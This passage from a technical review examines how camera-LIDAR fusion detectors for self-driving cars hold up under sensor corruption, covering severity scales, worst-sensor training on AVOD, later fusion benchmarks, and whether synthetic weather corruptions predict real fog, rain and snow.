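Severity 1 often has very little effect. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 95 percent in the mildest fog, the same as on clean images. In MSC-Bench, fog with a visibility of 300 or 150 metres barely affected the detectors, and scores fell sharply only at 50 metres. Thinner fog may have mattered so little because nuScenes scores cars only out to 50 metres. Two thirds of the fog average therefore comes from levels that nearly every detector handles well. Gaussian noise is an exception. At severity 1, it cut Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet accuracy from 70 to 54 percent.

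Corruption can also be so strong that it removes the object itself. *RoboBEV* (2023), a benchmark for camera-based driving systems, uses three severity levels, chosen to avoid performance drops so large that the conclusions become unreliable. Zhang and colleagues chose their harshest level to keep accuracy above chance, so that they could still trace where in the network the damage occurred. Even so, one of their classifiers classified only 5 percent of images correctly under the strongest Gaussian noise.

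If corruption is so strong that nearly every model fails, a tester cannot tell good models from bad ones, or a weak model from an impossible task. For images, Mu and Gilmer guard against this by checking that a person can still read the input. This check is much harder to apply to point clouds, because people struggle to recognise a distant car even in clean data. Counting the points left on each labelled object is a crude substitute.

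A severity scale that is reasonable for one task may be too harsh for another. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) applies ImageNet-C's five noise levels to vision-language models, but Hendrycks and Dietterich designed those levels for networks that name the main object in a photograph. A question about a small detail may become unanswerable at a severity where the main object is still recognizable.

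Testing only the middle severity level avoids both extremes and saves computing time, but it doesn't show how fast a model gets worse. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports its detection results on corrupted images at severity 3 alone. A single level can also mislead about which corruption is more harmful. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, one classifier scored 54 percent under Gaussian noise at severity 3 and 73 percent when a regular grid of pixels was missing. At severity 5, it scored 40 percent under the noise and 23 percent with the missing pixels. If all five levels have already been run, plotting the results requires no further testing and also shows where a detector stops working.

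## Corrupting one sensor at a time in a fusion detector

Some information is present in both the camera images and the LIDAR points, and a fusion detector can take it from either or from a mixture of the two. Every mixture gives the same answer on clean data, but the choice matters once one sensor's data are corrupted. Kim and Ghosh explain the problem with a linear model small enough to solve by hand, then test the remedy they derive from it on AVOD.

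### The linear argument

Suppose the quantity to predict, *y*, depends on three hidden parts of the scene. Only the camera captures $z_1$ (colour, for example), only the LIDAR captures $z_2$ (depth), and both capture $z_3$:

$$y = \beta_1^\top z_1 + \beta_2^\top z_2 + \beta_3^\top z_3$$

The β's are weights. A linear model that receives $z_1$ and $z_3$ from the camera and $z_2$ and $z_3$ from the LIDAR must use $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ as the weights on the private parts, $z_1$ and $z_2$. It can split the shared weight in any way between the camera's copy of $z_3$, with weight $g_1$, and the LIDAR's copy, with weight $g_2$, as long as $g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3$. Every such split predicts *y* perfectly on clean data, so clean accuracy doesn't distinguish a balanced model from a lopsided one.

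Now add independent noise with variance σ² to everything one sensor delivers. The expected squared error is

$$L_{\text{camera}} = \sigma^2\big(\lVert\beta_1\rVert^2 + \lVert g_1\rVert^2\big), \qquad L_{\text{LIDAR}} = \sigma^2\big(\lVert\beta_2\rVert^2 + \lVert g_2\rVert^2\big)$$

depending on which sensor is noisy. Take a case where each part is a single number, with weights 1 for the camera's private part, 3 for the LIDAR's and 4 for the shared part. The squared weights are then 1, 9 and 16. With σ² = 1, four ways of splitting the shared weight give these errors:

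| Shared weight on camera, LIDAR | Noisy camera | Noisy LIDAR | Both noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4 | 1 | 25 | 26 |
| 2, 2 | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| 3, 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 4, 0 | 17 | 9 | 26 |

Adding noise to both sensors during training, the obvious way to make a model robust, minimises the last column. This leads to the equal split, with a worst single-sensor error of 13. Directly minimising the worst single-sensor error puts three quarters of the shared weight on the camera and lowers that error to 10. The LIDAR already carries the larger private part, so the model does better when it takes most of the shared information from the camera.

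When neither private part dominates, the best split is

$$g_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert\beta_2\rVert^2 - \lVert\beta_1\rVert^2}{\lVert\beta_3\rVert^2}\right)\beta_3$$

which gives ½ × (1 + 8/16) × 4 = 3 in the example. If the two private parts are equally important, the formula returns the equal split, and training on noise in both sensors is already optimal. At the other extreme, if the LIDAR's private part outweighs the other two together, the best model takes all the shared information from the camera. The error with a noisy LIDAR still cannot fall below what the private part causes, because no other sensor has that information.

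The 3-to-1 split has a larger error than the equal split when both sensors are noisy (20 against 18) and a larger average error over the two single-sensor cases (10 against 9). It is the better choice only if the worse of the two single-sensor failures matters most. That is a reasonable priority for a car, which has to keep driving whichever sensor fails.

Kim and Ghosh repeat the analysis for an attacker who picks the most harmful small change to the input. They conclude that ordinary adversarial training on both sensors can do as well as training on the worst sensor, provided the parts private to each sensor are fairly balanced. But in the example, an attack on both sensors does the same damage under every split in the table, so adversarial training on both could reach the balanced split but would not favor it over the lopsided ones.

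### Training on the worse sensor

For a deep network, nobody knows which internal features hold the shared information, so nobody can set the split by hand. Kim and Ghosh instead define a loss that training can minimise. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the detector's usual loss and $\epsilon_i$ is the corruption of sensor *i*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaxSSN}} = \max_i\ \mathcal{L}\big(y,\ f(x_1, \ldots, x_i + \epsilon_i, \ldots, x_n)\big)$$

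where SSN stands for single-source noise. The training program alternates between clean and corrupted batches. On a corrupted batch it runs the network once with only the images damaged and once with only the points damaged, then updates the weights using whichever run had the larger loss. A cheaper version skips the comparison and damages the two sensors in turn.

They also propose a new fusion layer. AVOD normally merges the two sensor streams by averaging them channel by channel, where a channel is one of the feature maps the network computes. The first camera channel mixes with the first LIDAR channel, and so on, so noise from one sensor enters every output. The replacement, the *latent ensemble layer*, builds each output channel as a weighted sum of any channels from either sensor. A penalty pushes most of the weights towards zero, so some outputs can draw on one sensor alone.

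Two scores measure the result. If $\mathrm{AP}_i$ is the average precision with only sensor *i* corrupted,

$$\mathrm{minAP} = \min_i \mathrm{AP}_i, \qquad \mathrm{maxDiffAP} = \max_{i,j}\,\lvert \mathrm{AP}_i - \mathrm{AP}_j\rvert$$

A high minAP means that the detector works whichever sensor is damaged. A low maxDiffAP means only that the detector scores about the same in both cases, so one that scored 10 each time would have a perfect maxDiffAP of zero. With two sensors, minAP plus maxDiffAP is the score for the less harmful corruption, which Kim and Ghosh do not list separately.

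### The AVOD results

The table gives 3D AP for easy cars on the KITTI validation frames under Gaussian noise, averaged over the five runs. The fourth and fifth columns show the two single-sensor tests, with the more harmful test first.

| Fusion layer | Training data | Clean | Worse sensor noisy (minAP) | Other sensor noisy | Both noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | clean only | 76.4 | 47.4 | 74.1 | 28.1 |
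| Averaging | noise in both sensors | 76.0 | 61.5 | 76.0 | 61.3 |
| Averaging | noise in the worse sensor | 76.3 | 71.7 | 75.4 | 69.3 |
| Latent ensemble | clean only | 77.8 | 62.0 | 65.7 | 46.8 |
| Latent ensemble | noise in both sensors | 75.0 | 74.2 | 75.8 | 74.2 |
| Latent ensemble | noise in the worse sensor | 74.3 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 67.7 |

Noise in one sensor lowered the ordinary detector's score by 29 points, while noise in the other lowered it by about 2. Training on the worse of these two cases recovered most of the loss, raising minAP from 47.4 to 71.7 with almost no change in the clean score for easy cars.

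The new layer raised minAP to 62.0 without noise in training, but the score with the other sensor noisy fell from 74.1 to 65.7. The average of the two single-sensor scores therefore rose only from about 61 to 64. For cars of moderate difficulty, this average rose from 53.1 to 54.4. The layer mostly evened out the damage between the two sensors, much as moving shared weight from one copy to the other does in the linear model. It also helped when both sensors were noisy, as the equal split does in the linear model.

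Kim and Ghosh report downsampling results only for their new latent ensemble layer. Training on the worse sensor raised that layer's minAP from 61.7 to 73.3 for easy cars and from 51.7 to 57.9 for moderate ones. Without results for the averaging layer, it is unclear whether the latent ensemble layer itself helps against downsampling. According to the paper's appendix, the deleted image rows turn black, so the image gains false edges.

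### How well the results support the theory

The theory predicts that training on the worse sensor beats training on noise in both, at least on minAP. With the averaging layer it did, by 10 points. With the latent ensemble layer, it did worse for easy cars (68.2 against 74.2) but slightly better for moderate cars (60.4 against 58.3).

A third design, which stacks the two sensors' channels, is the closest to the linear model. Kim and Ghosh trained it on clean data, then retrained only the later layers on noise. Retraining with noise in both sensors gave a minAP of 68.2 for easy cars, compared with 64.4 for noise in the worse sensor and 44.3 for the alternating version, which takes less computation. The theory's predictions held least well in this network, despite its similarity to the linear model. Kim and Ghosh suggest that stacking produces many channels that mix freely, so the network needs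 stronger guidance during training.

A second prediction of the linear model also failed with the averaging layer. The model predicts that training on noise in both sensors is the best preparation for noise in both sensors, but in AVOD this scored 61.3 on that test, while training on the worse sensor scored 69.3. Deep networks learn their features as well as how to divide weight between them, and the linear model covers only the division. I think the linear argument explains well why a fusion detector can be lopsided, but it is a weak guide to which training method will fix it.

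The experiment leaves other gaps:

- *Which sensor was weaker.* Kim and Ghosh never state it, for any of their models. The LIDAR is the likelier candidate, since KITTI's strict overlap threshold makes accurate distance essential. If so, image noise strong enough to push half the mid-grey pixel values to black or white cost AVOD only about 2 points, and the detector was hardly using its camera for easy cars.
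- *Clean accuracy.* The text describes the original performance as preserved, apart from a small decrease for moderate cars in the bird's-eye view. In the averaging network trained on the worse sensor, that "small" decrease was from 86.5 to 79.6, and the 3D score for moderate cars fell from 72.7 to 67.1. The experiment predates KITTI's switch to forty recall levels. With eleven levels, missing one of them can cost up to 9 points, so a slight loss of recall may explain much of the drop.
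- *Variation between networks.* The five runs redraw the noise for the same trained network, and the resulting intervals are mostly below half a point. They do not show how much the scores would change if someone trained the network again from a different starting point.
- *Training on the test.* The robust networks trained on the same kind of corruption that later tested them, and Kim and Ghosh did not test the noise-trained networks on downsampled data or the reverse. The 62.0 for the latent ensemble layer escapes this objection, because that network saw only clean data.

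### What later fusion detectors rely on

Fusion detectors have improved a great deal since AVOD, but many still rely more heavily on one sensor than the other. The table shows mean AP on the nuScenes version of the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, averaged over five severities. The "narrow LIDAR view" column gives results with part of the scanner's field of view removed, and the "pose errors" column gives results when mistakes in the car's recorded position shift many points together.

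| Detector | Input | Clean | Image noise | Point noise | Narrow LIDAR view | Pose errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | camera | 41.7 | 15.0 | – | – | – |
| CenterPoint | LIDAR | 59.3 | – | 45.8 | 20.8 | 11.0 |
| FUTR3D | both | 64.2 | 55.0 | 58.9 | 26.3 | 31.9 |
| TransFusion | both | 66.4 | 64.5 | 55.1 | 24.6 | 9.0 |
| BEVFusion | both | 68.5 | 64.4 | 60.6 | 27.2 | 27.6 |

Every fusion detector beat the LIDAR-only CenterPoint under point noise and the camera-only BEVFormer under image noise, so fusion gives some protection. Dong and colleagues also found a trade-off between robustness to image noise and robustness to pose errors. FUTR3D tolerates image noise less well than TransFusion, but under pose errors it scored 31.9 while TransFusion scored 9.0, below CenterPoint. They attribute this to how much each detector relies on images and on points, as expected from the linear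 argument. BEVFusion did fairly well on both, though, so the trade-off is not strict.

The narrow-view column is more worrying. All three fusion detectors scored below 28 in that test even though the cameras were undamaged, and BEVFormer reaches 41.7 with clean cameras alone. The fusion detectors therefore failed to use camera data that was sufficient for a much better score.

On KITTI, how much a clean camera image helps depends on the detector. With Gaussian noise in the points, the fusion detector EPNet fell from 82.7 to 60.9 on cars of moderate difficulty, about the same score as the LIDAR-only PointRCNN (61.2). Focals Conv, another fusion detector, fell only from 85.9 to 82.1. When Dong and colleagues added noise to both of its sensors, its accuracy fell further, to below that of LIDAR-only detectors, which image noise cannot affect.

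Yu, Tao and colleagues, in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2023), simulated faults they had encountered on real vehicles, including missing cameras, mud on the lens, a LIDAR that covers only the front, and frozen sensor data. They also simulated objects that return no LIDAR points, as a wet black car sometimes does. BEVFusion kept 97 percent of its mean AP on clean data under the camera faults and 46 percent under the LIDAR faults. CenterPoint, which uses no camera, kept 41 percent under the LIDAR faults.

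When Yu and colleagues removed all LIDAR points, the three fusion detectors they tested (PointAugmenting, MVX-Net and TransFusion) scored zero. DETR3D, a camera-only detector, scores 34.9 on the same dataset. The fusion detectors failed because they attach image features to LIDAR points or use features from the point cloud to look up the relevant part of the image, and neither works without points. Deleting all the points on half of the objects roughly halved the scores, even though those objects were still visible in the camera images.

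TransFusion showed the opposite behaviour with cameras, scoring 66.9 with all six and 64.4 with only the front one. A small drop is not enough to show that a detector uses its cameras well, because one that ignored them would score the same when they failed. Yu and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, under which a fusion detector with one sensor disrupted should do no worse than a good detector that uses only the other sensor.

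The 2026 detector by Song and colleagues allows a close check of this standard, because they also ran it with each sensor alone. Clean camera images helped when the points were moderately damaged. With patches cut out of the point cloud, the LIDAR-only version scored 63.0 and the fused version 70.2. The cameras added almost nothing in two other tests, where a backup would be most useful. With Gaussian noise in the points, the LIDAR-only version scored 59.8 and the fused version 59.9. With a narrowed LIDAR view, both scored 47.3, below the 53.3 that the camera-only version scores on clean images.

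### Sensors that are damaged but still present

Newer designs largely avoid total collapse when the LIDAR is lost. MoME, a 2025 detector, has separate decoders for camera data, LIDAR data and both together, and a router sends each candidate object to one of them. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) reports that MoME scored 42.4 on nuScenes with the LIDAR removed, while TransFusion scored zero. Three other designs, UniBEV, CMT and MetaBEV, scored between 35 and 39.

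A missing sensor is easy to recognise, however, because its data are absent. A damaged sensor still delivers data of the expected shape, and the network may process them as if nothing were wrong. In the same study, MoME scored 10.8 under simulated interference from another LIDAR, which moves a small share of the points far from their true positions. That is about a quarter of its score with no LIDAR at all. BEVFusion scored 67.3 on this corruption, though that figure averages five severities and MoME's comes from severity 2 alone. Thai and colleagues do not explain MoME's low score, which could also come from a fault in the test. If the result is right, a router that copes with missing data can still fail badly on corrupted data.

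Their own method repairs the damaged features inside an existing detector without retraining it. They insert small networks where the camera and LIDAR streams enter the fusion step. Each network computes a correction, multiplies it by a scale that starts at zero, and adds it to the original features, so the detector's output is unchanged before training. Training uses the ordinary detection loss and adjusts only the inserted networks. For Focals Conv, the networks add about 0.1 million parameters to 47.5 million and 3.5 milliseconds to a running time of 43.5 milliseconds.

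On KITTI-C, the repair raised Focals Conv's mean AP over 20 corruption types from 73.65 to 77.01, and the clean score stayed at about 86. More than four fifths of the total gain came from snow, rain and fog. Under rain, the score rose from 42.0 to 62.2. Scores under Gaussian noise rose only slightly, from 81.5 to 82.5 for noise in the points and from 81.4 to 81.7 for noise in the images, partly because Focals Conv had little to recover. MVX-Net had more to recover, and repairing only its camera features raised its score under image noise from 70.5 to 75.3. On nuScenes, the repaired MoME gained one point under corruption and lost half a point on clean data.

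This approach also has limits. With the LIDAR removed, the repair had no features to correct and lowered MoME's score from 42.4 to 42.1. Interference from another LIDAR remained a severe problem, with a score of only 16.3 after the repair.

Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, place the correction one step later. (They are a different group from the one behind KITTI-C.) Their module works on the fused bird's-eye view map, just before the layers that produce the boxes, and the original detector again stays fixed. It has three parts:

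1. The first part rescales the whole map, to undo global shifts such as those caused by darkness.
2. The second estimates how reliable each cell of the map is. Its training target is the number of LIDAR points in the cell after corruption divided by the number before.
3. The third adds corrections, mainly in the cells that the second part marks as unreliable.

The module's training data was 49 percent clean frames, 21 percent frames with damaged images, 21 percent with damaged LIDAR data and 9 percent with both. At the highest severity, the module raised BEVFusion's mean AP from 58.8 to 63.2 in simulated low light, and from 60.0 to 63.6 with water on the lens. Gains under most LIDAR faults were smaller, at 0.7 to 2.2 points. Under beam reduction, mean AP rose more, from 12.1 to 17.5, but remained very low.

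*MambaFusion*, from the same year, builds the reliability estimate into the detector instead of adding it afterwards. For each cell of the bird's-eye view, a small network weighs the camera against the LIDAR using cues such as point density, distance and agreement between cameras. Training also randomly drops one sensor's data with a probability of 15 percent. In tests with camera calibration errors of 1 degree and 10 centimetres, a separate module that realigns the two sensors' features reduced the loss in the nuScenes detection score from 5.3 points to 3.2.

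### Whether the gains carry over to new corruptions

A manufacturer cannot train a detector on every fault it will encounter, so robust training is most useful if it also helps against faults absent from the training data. Few of these studies test whether it does.

Song and colleagues pretrained their network on the benchmark's own corruption types, an extreme case of training on the test conditions. They corrupted driving images at all five severities, hid three quarters of each image, and trained the network to reconstruct the clean original. The gain in simulated rain is 30 points on KITTI but only 2.6 points on nuScenes (from 66.2 to 68.8). nuScenes contains real rain, which Dong and colleagues think is why most detectors trained on it resist simulated weather. Part of the gain on KITTI may therefore come from showing the network rain for the first time.

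Song and colleagues also pretrained on one kind of noise and tested on others. With Gaussian noise in the test images, the result was 73.0 after pretraining on the same noise, 62.1 after salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) and 59.1 after Poisson noise. The table labels these numbers as losses, with lower values better, but the label seems to be reversed, because otherwise pretraining on the test noise would make the network worse at removing it. If so, the result is 11 to 14 points worse when the noise changes.

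Thai and colleagues trained their camera repair network on 12 families of image corruption at severities 1 to 3 and tested it at severities 1 to 5. Severities 4 and 5 were new to the network, but the published averages combine them with the lower severities. There is no separate test on unseen corruption types.

The post-fusion module provides the most direct evidence. Its eight training corruptions do not include snow, fog or strong sunlight, yet with the module BEVFusion's scores rose from 62.8 to 65.5 in snow, from 54.1 to 67.9 in fog and from 64.4 to 65.6 in strong sunlight. The gain in fog was by far the largest, but two of the training corruptions resemble fog. Simulated water on the lens adds haze to the whole image, and another corruption deletes distant LIDAR points. The three "before" scores also match those in the 2023 benchmark by Dong and colleagues. They probably come from that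 benchmark's copy of BEVFusion rather than the copy that received the module, so part of each gain may reflect a difference between the two copies.

Dong and colleagues found that several general-purpose ways of varying the training images and point clouds hardly improved robustness. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned detectors on the simulated faults themselves, but the detectors improved only moderately and still scored far below their clean results. By comparison, the robust training in the AVOD experiment closed more than four fifths of the gap for easy cars under the noise used in training. Testing that network on beam reduction would have shown how much of the recovery was specific to the noise.

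## Whether synthetic corruptions predict real sensor failures

Nearly all the experiments so far used software to corrupt the data, but a car on the road meets dirt, darkness and failing hardware. Whether synthetic results carry over depends on what the tester wants to predict. The tester may need corrupted data that looks like a faulty sensor's output, a loss of accuracy about as large as a real fault would cause, or only the correct ranking of competing models, even if every score is too high or too low.

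Any one of these can hold without the others. If three detectors lose 5, 10 and 20 points in real fog and 10, 20 and 40 points in simulated fog, the simulation doubles every loss but still ranks the detectors correctly. An engineer could use the simulated results to choose between the detectors, but not to decide whether a car may drive in fog.

### Ranking models in real bad weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested the ranking claim on segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes recorded in ordinary weather in and around Germany. They scored each network on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a set of real driving images from night, fog, rain and snow. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is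 1 if the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | all of ACDC | 0.76 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | snow | 0.87 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | fog | 0.68 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Fog | fog | 0.35 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | night | 0.27 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

The intervals assume 26 independent networks, the number of designs that Agnihotri and colleagues list for Cityscapes. Many of these are variants of one another, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

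How realistic a synthetic corruption looked mattered little. Synthetic snow looks different from real snow, but it gave the best match. Synthetic frost, which lays a picture of frost over the image, predicted scores in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The poor result for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions when comparing models, and that researchers do not need to record real ones. A correlation of 0.76 is weak support for that, since it leaves about 42 percent of the variation in the real scores unexplained. The result also provides little evidence about the corruptions that Kim and Ghosh used. Gaussian noise and pixelation are among the 15 synthetic corruptions, but ACDC has no set of images that differ from clear ones only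 in noise or resolution. Its night images contain sensor noise, but also darkness, headlights and glare.

### Clean accuracy as a rival predictor

A good network tends to score well on everything, so two tests can agree because both measure general quality. Let *S* be the score on synthetic corruptions, *R* the score in real conditions and *C* the score on clean data. The correlation between *S* and *R* that remains after accounting for *C* is

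$$r_{SR\cdot C} = \frac{r_{SR} - r_{SC}\,r_{RC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{SC}^2)(1 - r_{RC}^2)}}$$

If the clean score correlates at 0.85 with both of the other scores, controlling for it reduces a raw correlation of 0.76 between them to 0.13. If it correlates at 0.6 with both, the correlation only falls to 0.62. Agnihotri and colleagues do not report how strongly the clean score correlates with the others, so their result doesn't show whether the synthetic test is useful or nearly redundant. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports some correlation between clean accuracy and corruption robustness in segmentation networks, but not in enough detail to settle this.

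An earlier result has the same weakness. In 2019, *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* reported that detectors that scored better on synthetic corruptions were also more robust in real rain, snow and fog. It also reported that corruption robustness rises with accuracy on clean images, so differences in clean accuracy could explain the first finding.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, removed the effect of clean accuracy from a comparison of 204 image classifiers. They first fitted a curve β that predicts a classifier's accuracy on a new test set from its accuracy on the ordinary one, using only standard models. *Effective robustness* is whatever a classifier *f* achieves beyond that prediction:

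$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

Effective robustness is a classifier's accuracy on a new test beyond what its accuracy on the original test predicts. If classifiers that score 80 percent on the original test usually score 70 on the new one, a classifier that scores 80 and 73 has an effective robustness of 3 points. On ImageNetV2, which recreates the original test set with new photographs, accuracy on the original test predicted the standard models' scores almost perfectly. Effective robustness to synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues found no single synthetic corruption that consistently predicted robustness to natural changes, though brightness and Gaussian blur did better than most.

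The ImageNetV2 result doesn't carry over directly to sensor faults. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary, undamaged photographs, and there is no strong reason to expect noise tolerance to help with them. But the result shows how much of an apparent match can come from clean accuracy.

The choice of corruptions also affects how well a test predicts. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) sorts 40 corruptions into six categories, such as blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions. It puts two corruptions in the same category if training on them had similar effects on robustness to the other corruptions. Across 21 classifiers, the losses under two corruptions from the same category correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.10 for two from different categories.

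They then built test suites of six corruptions each. The average correlation with the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 was 0.69 for suites that drew on two categories and 0.75 for suites that drew on all six. This suggests that testing with only noise and downsampling reveals little about how a network handles darkness or glare, and that adding a third kind of noise would hardly help.

### Real rain and real night in nuScenes

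Dong and colleagues state that detectors perform consistently in synthetic and real bad weather. Their evidence comes from nuScenes, which labels each scene as sunny or rainy and as day or night. The table shows the mean AP of ten detectors.

| Detector | Input | Real sun | Real rain | Synthetic rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | both | 67.2 | 68.7 | 66.1 |
| TransFusion | both | 66.2 | 66.6 | 65.4 |
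| FUTR3D | both | 63.7 | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| CenterPoint | LIDAR | 56.0 | 54.2 | 56.1 |
| SSN | LIDAR | 47.0 | 44.2 | 46.5 |
| BEVFormer | camera | 41.0 | 44.0 | 25.0 |
| DETR3D | camera | 34.3 | 36.3 | 20.4 |
| PointPillars | LIDAR | 27.6 | 27.1 | 27.7 |
| FCOS3D | camera | 23.9 | 23.2 | 13.0 |
| PGD | camera | 23.1 | 22.3 | 13.5 |

The LIDAR-only detectors scored about the same in synthetic rain, real rain and sunshine, so neither kind of rain affected them much. Synthetic rain lowered the camera-only detectors' scores by about 40 percent or more compared with sunny scenes, while real rain changed them by at most 7 percent and raised two of them. Dong and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of drawing realistic rain into images.

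They also point out that the detectors' relative performance is consistent, which is nearly true. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores and equals 1 if the order is identical, is 0.95 between synthetic and real rain. But it is exactly 1 between sunshine and real rain, because all ten detectors rank in the same order. So the sunshine scores were enough to show which detector would do best in real rain on nuScenes, without the synthetic rain.

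Dong and colleagues used the same type of rain simulation on the point clouds of KITTI-C, where it cut the AP of the LIDAR-only detector PV-RCNN from 84.39 to 51.58. The simulated rain has no effect on nuScenes, so the comparison there also cannot show that this large drop is realistic.

The night scenes are the dataset's closest test of camera noise, and they show how hard real recordings are to interpret. BEVFormer's score fell 49 percent, from 41.9 by day to 21.2 at night. But CenterPoint's score fell 45 percent, from 56.7 to 31.0, although it uses no camera and LIDAR supplies its own light. Something other than darkness must have made the night scenes harder, and it could also account for most of BEVFormer's loss. One candidate is a different mix of objects, since mean AP gives every class equal weight and some classes may be scarce at night.

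### The same detectors in simulated and real fog

The comparison is clearer for fog, because He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the same LIDAR-based detectors on both simulated and real fog in *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather*. They took detectors trained on clean KITTI data and scored them on the simulated fog of KITTI-C. Without retraining, they then scored them on 442 samples from DENSE, a dataset recorded in northern Europe in real fog with visibility between 20 and 100 metres. DiffFusion is their own detector, which tries to restore the damaged images and point clouds before combining them. The scores are for cars of moderate difficulty.

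| Detector | Input | Clean KITTI | Simulated fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focals Conv | both | 85.9 | 44.6 | 4.3 |
| DiffFusion | both | 85.1 | 73.4 | 31.9 |
| PV-RCNN | LIDAR | 84.4 | 79.5 | 13.8 |
| Part-A² | LIDAR | 82.5 | 71.6 | 21.3 |
| SECOND | LIDAR | 81.6 | 74.1 | 30.5 |
| PointRCNN | LIDAR | 80.6 | 72.1 | 28.6 |
| PointPillars | LIDAR | 78.4 | 64.3 | 23.9 |

The simulated losses are far smaller than the real ones. PV-RCNN lost 5 points in simulated fog and 71 in real fog, even though He and colleagues used a looser threshold on DENSE, counting a box as correct at an overlap of 0.5 instead of KITTI's 0.7.

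Part of this mismatch comes from differences in fog severity. KITTI-C sets fog density with a coefficient α, which rises from 0.005 to 0.06 per metre over five levels. Visibility is roughly 3/α, so the levels correspond to about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 metres. Only the two densest levels fall within the range of the DENSE recordings, so the average over all five mostly reflects thinner fog.

Another part of the drop probably comes from the new sensors and roads, which can lower a detector's score even in fine weather. He and colleagues report no score for clear-weather DENSE data, so readers can't separate the two effects using the table. They attribute the drop to the difference between synthetic and real fog, but that is only one possible explanation.

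In this case the synthetic test gave some information about real fog that clean accuracy did not. Focals Conv had the best clean score of the seven detectors but came last in both simulated and real fog. The simulated ranking was badly wrong about PV-RCNN, however, which came first in simulated fog and sixth in real fog. The rank correlation with real fog is 0.39 for the simulated scores and −0.32 for the clean ones, but seven detectors are too few to make much of either number.

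### Real and simulated damage in S2R-Bench

Wang and colleagues built S2R-Bench to compare real sensor anomalies with simulated ones. They drove about 700 kilometres in and around Beijing between December 2023 and January 2024 with a camera, an 80-beam LIDAR and two radars, and labelled 10,117 frames. Roughly 8,000 of these were recorded in snow, fog, strong light, tunnels and other difficult conditions, and the rest in normal weather. They then corrupted normal-weather recordings with four existing tools, namely the code behind KITTI-C, *MultiCorrupt*, *Robo3D* and RoboDepth (images only).

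The table shows 3D AP on moderate-difficulty cars for two detectors trained on the clean recordings, PointPillars for LIDAR and SMOKE for camera images.

| Sensor and condition | Real | KITTI-C code | MultiCorrupt | Robo3D | RoboDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDAR, light snow | 54.1 | 25.6 | 33.2 | 15.1 | – |
| LIDAR, moderate snow | 58.2 | 22.7 | 33.2 | 18.6 | – |
| LIDAR, fog | 37.6 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 24.4 | – |
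| LIDAR, strong light | 31.1 | 24.6 | 33.2 | 33.2 | – |
| Camera, light snow | 25.2 | 21.8 | 31.4 | 38.8 | 23.1 |
| Camera, moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 | 22.4 | 38.8 | 16.4 |
| Camera, fog | 7.9 | 29.9 | 22.7 | 38.8 | 30.6 |
| Camera, blur | 15.0 | 23.3 | 29.6 | 38.8 | 28.6 |
| Camera, misalignment | 15.8 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 38.8 |

*Robo3D* has the same camera score, 38.8, in every row, most likely because it left the images alone and 38.8 is the clean score. *MultiCorrupt* describes *Robo3D* as a suite for models that use only LIDAR. The misalignment row also supports this explanation, because the simulators imitate misalignment by moving the points and not the image, and all four programs give 38.8 there. By the same reasoning, 33.2 is probably the LIDAR detector's clean score. The scores may therefore be misleading where they appear to show that the simulators make snow much too harsh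 for LIDAR and fog much too mild for cameras.

If so, the LIDAR detector scored about 21 points higher in real light snow than on the undamaged recordings that the simulators started from. Since snow doesn't improve a laser scan, the snowy recordings must show easier scenes, perhaps with fewer or closer cars. We then can't learn much from the difference between 54.1 and 15.1 about how realistic the simulated snow is.

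The camera results have the opposite problem. SMOKE uses no LIDAR data, so misalignment between the two sensors cannot affect it, yet it scored only 15.8 on the real misaligned recordings. Wang and colleagues collected these on uneven roads and over speed bumps. A bump tilts the camera, which could mislead a detector that infers distance from a single image, and the roads and traffic were also different. Together these effects lowered the score by up to 23 points, even though the images were undamaged. By the same measure, real fog lowered the score by 31 points, and the three simulators that altered the image lowered it by 8 to 16. Real fog may well be worse than simulated fog, but this comparison cannot show by how much.

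### Blur, noise and a tolerance of 30 percent

Dust or mist on the lens blurred the real images in the blur test. The mist formed on snowy days because of the large difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures. Wang and colleagues describe Gaussian noise as their model for this condition, but noise and mist have opposite effects on an image. Mist averages neighbouring pixels, so an edge of 100 brightness levels that it spreads over five pixels becomes five steps of 20. Gaussian noise with a sigma of 20 leaves the edge where it was and adds false differences of about 28 levels between neighbouring pixels everywhere else.

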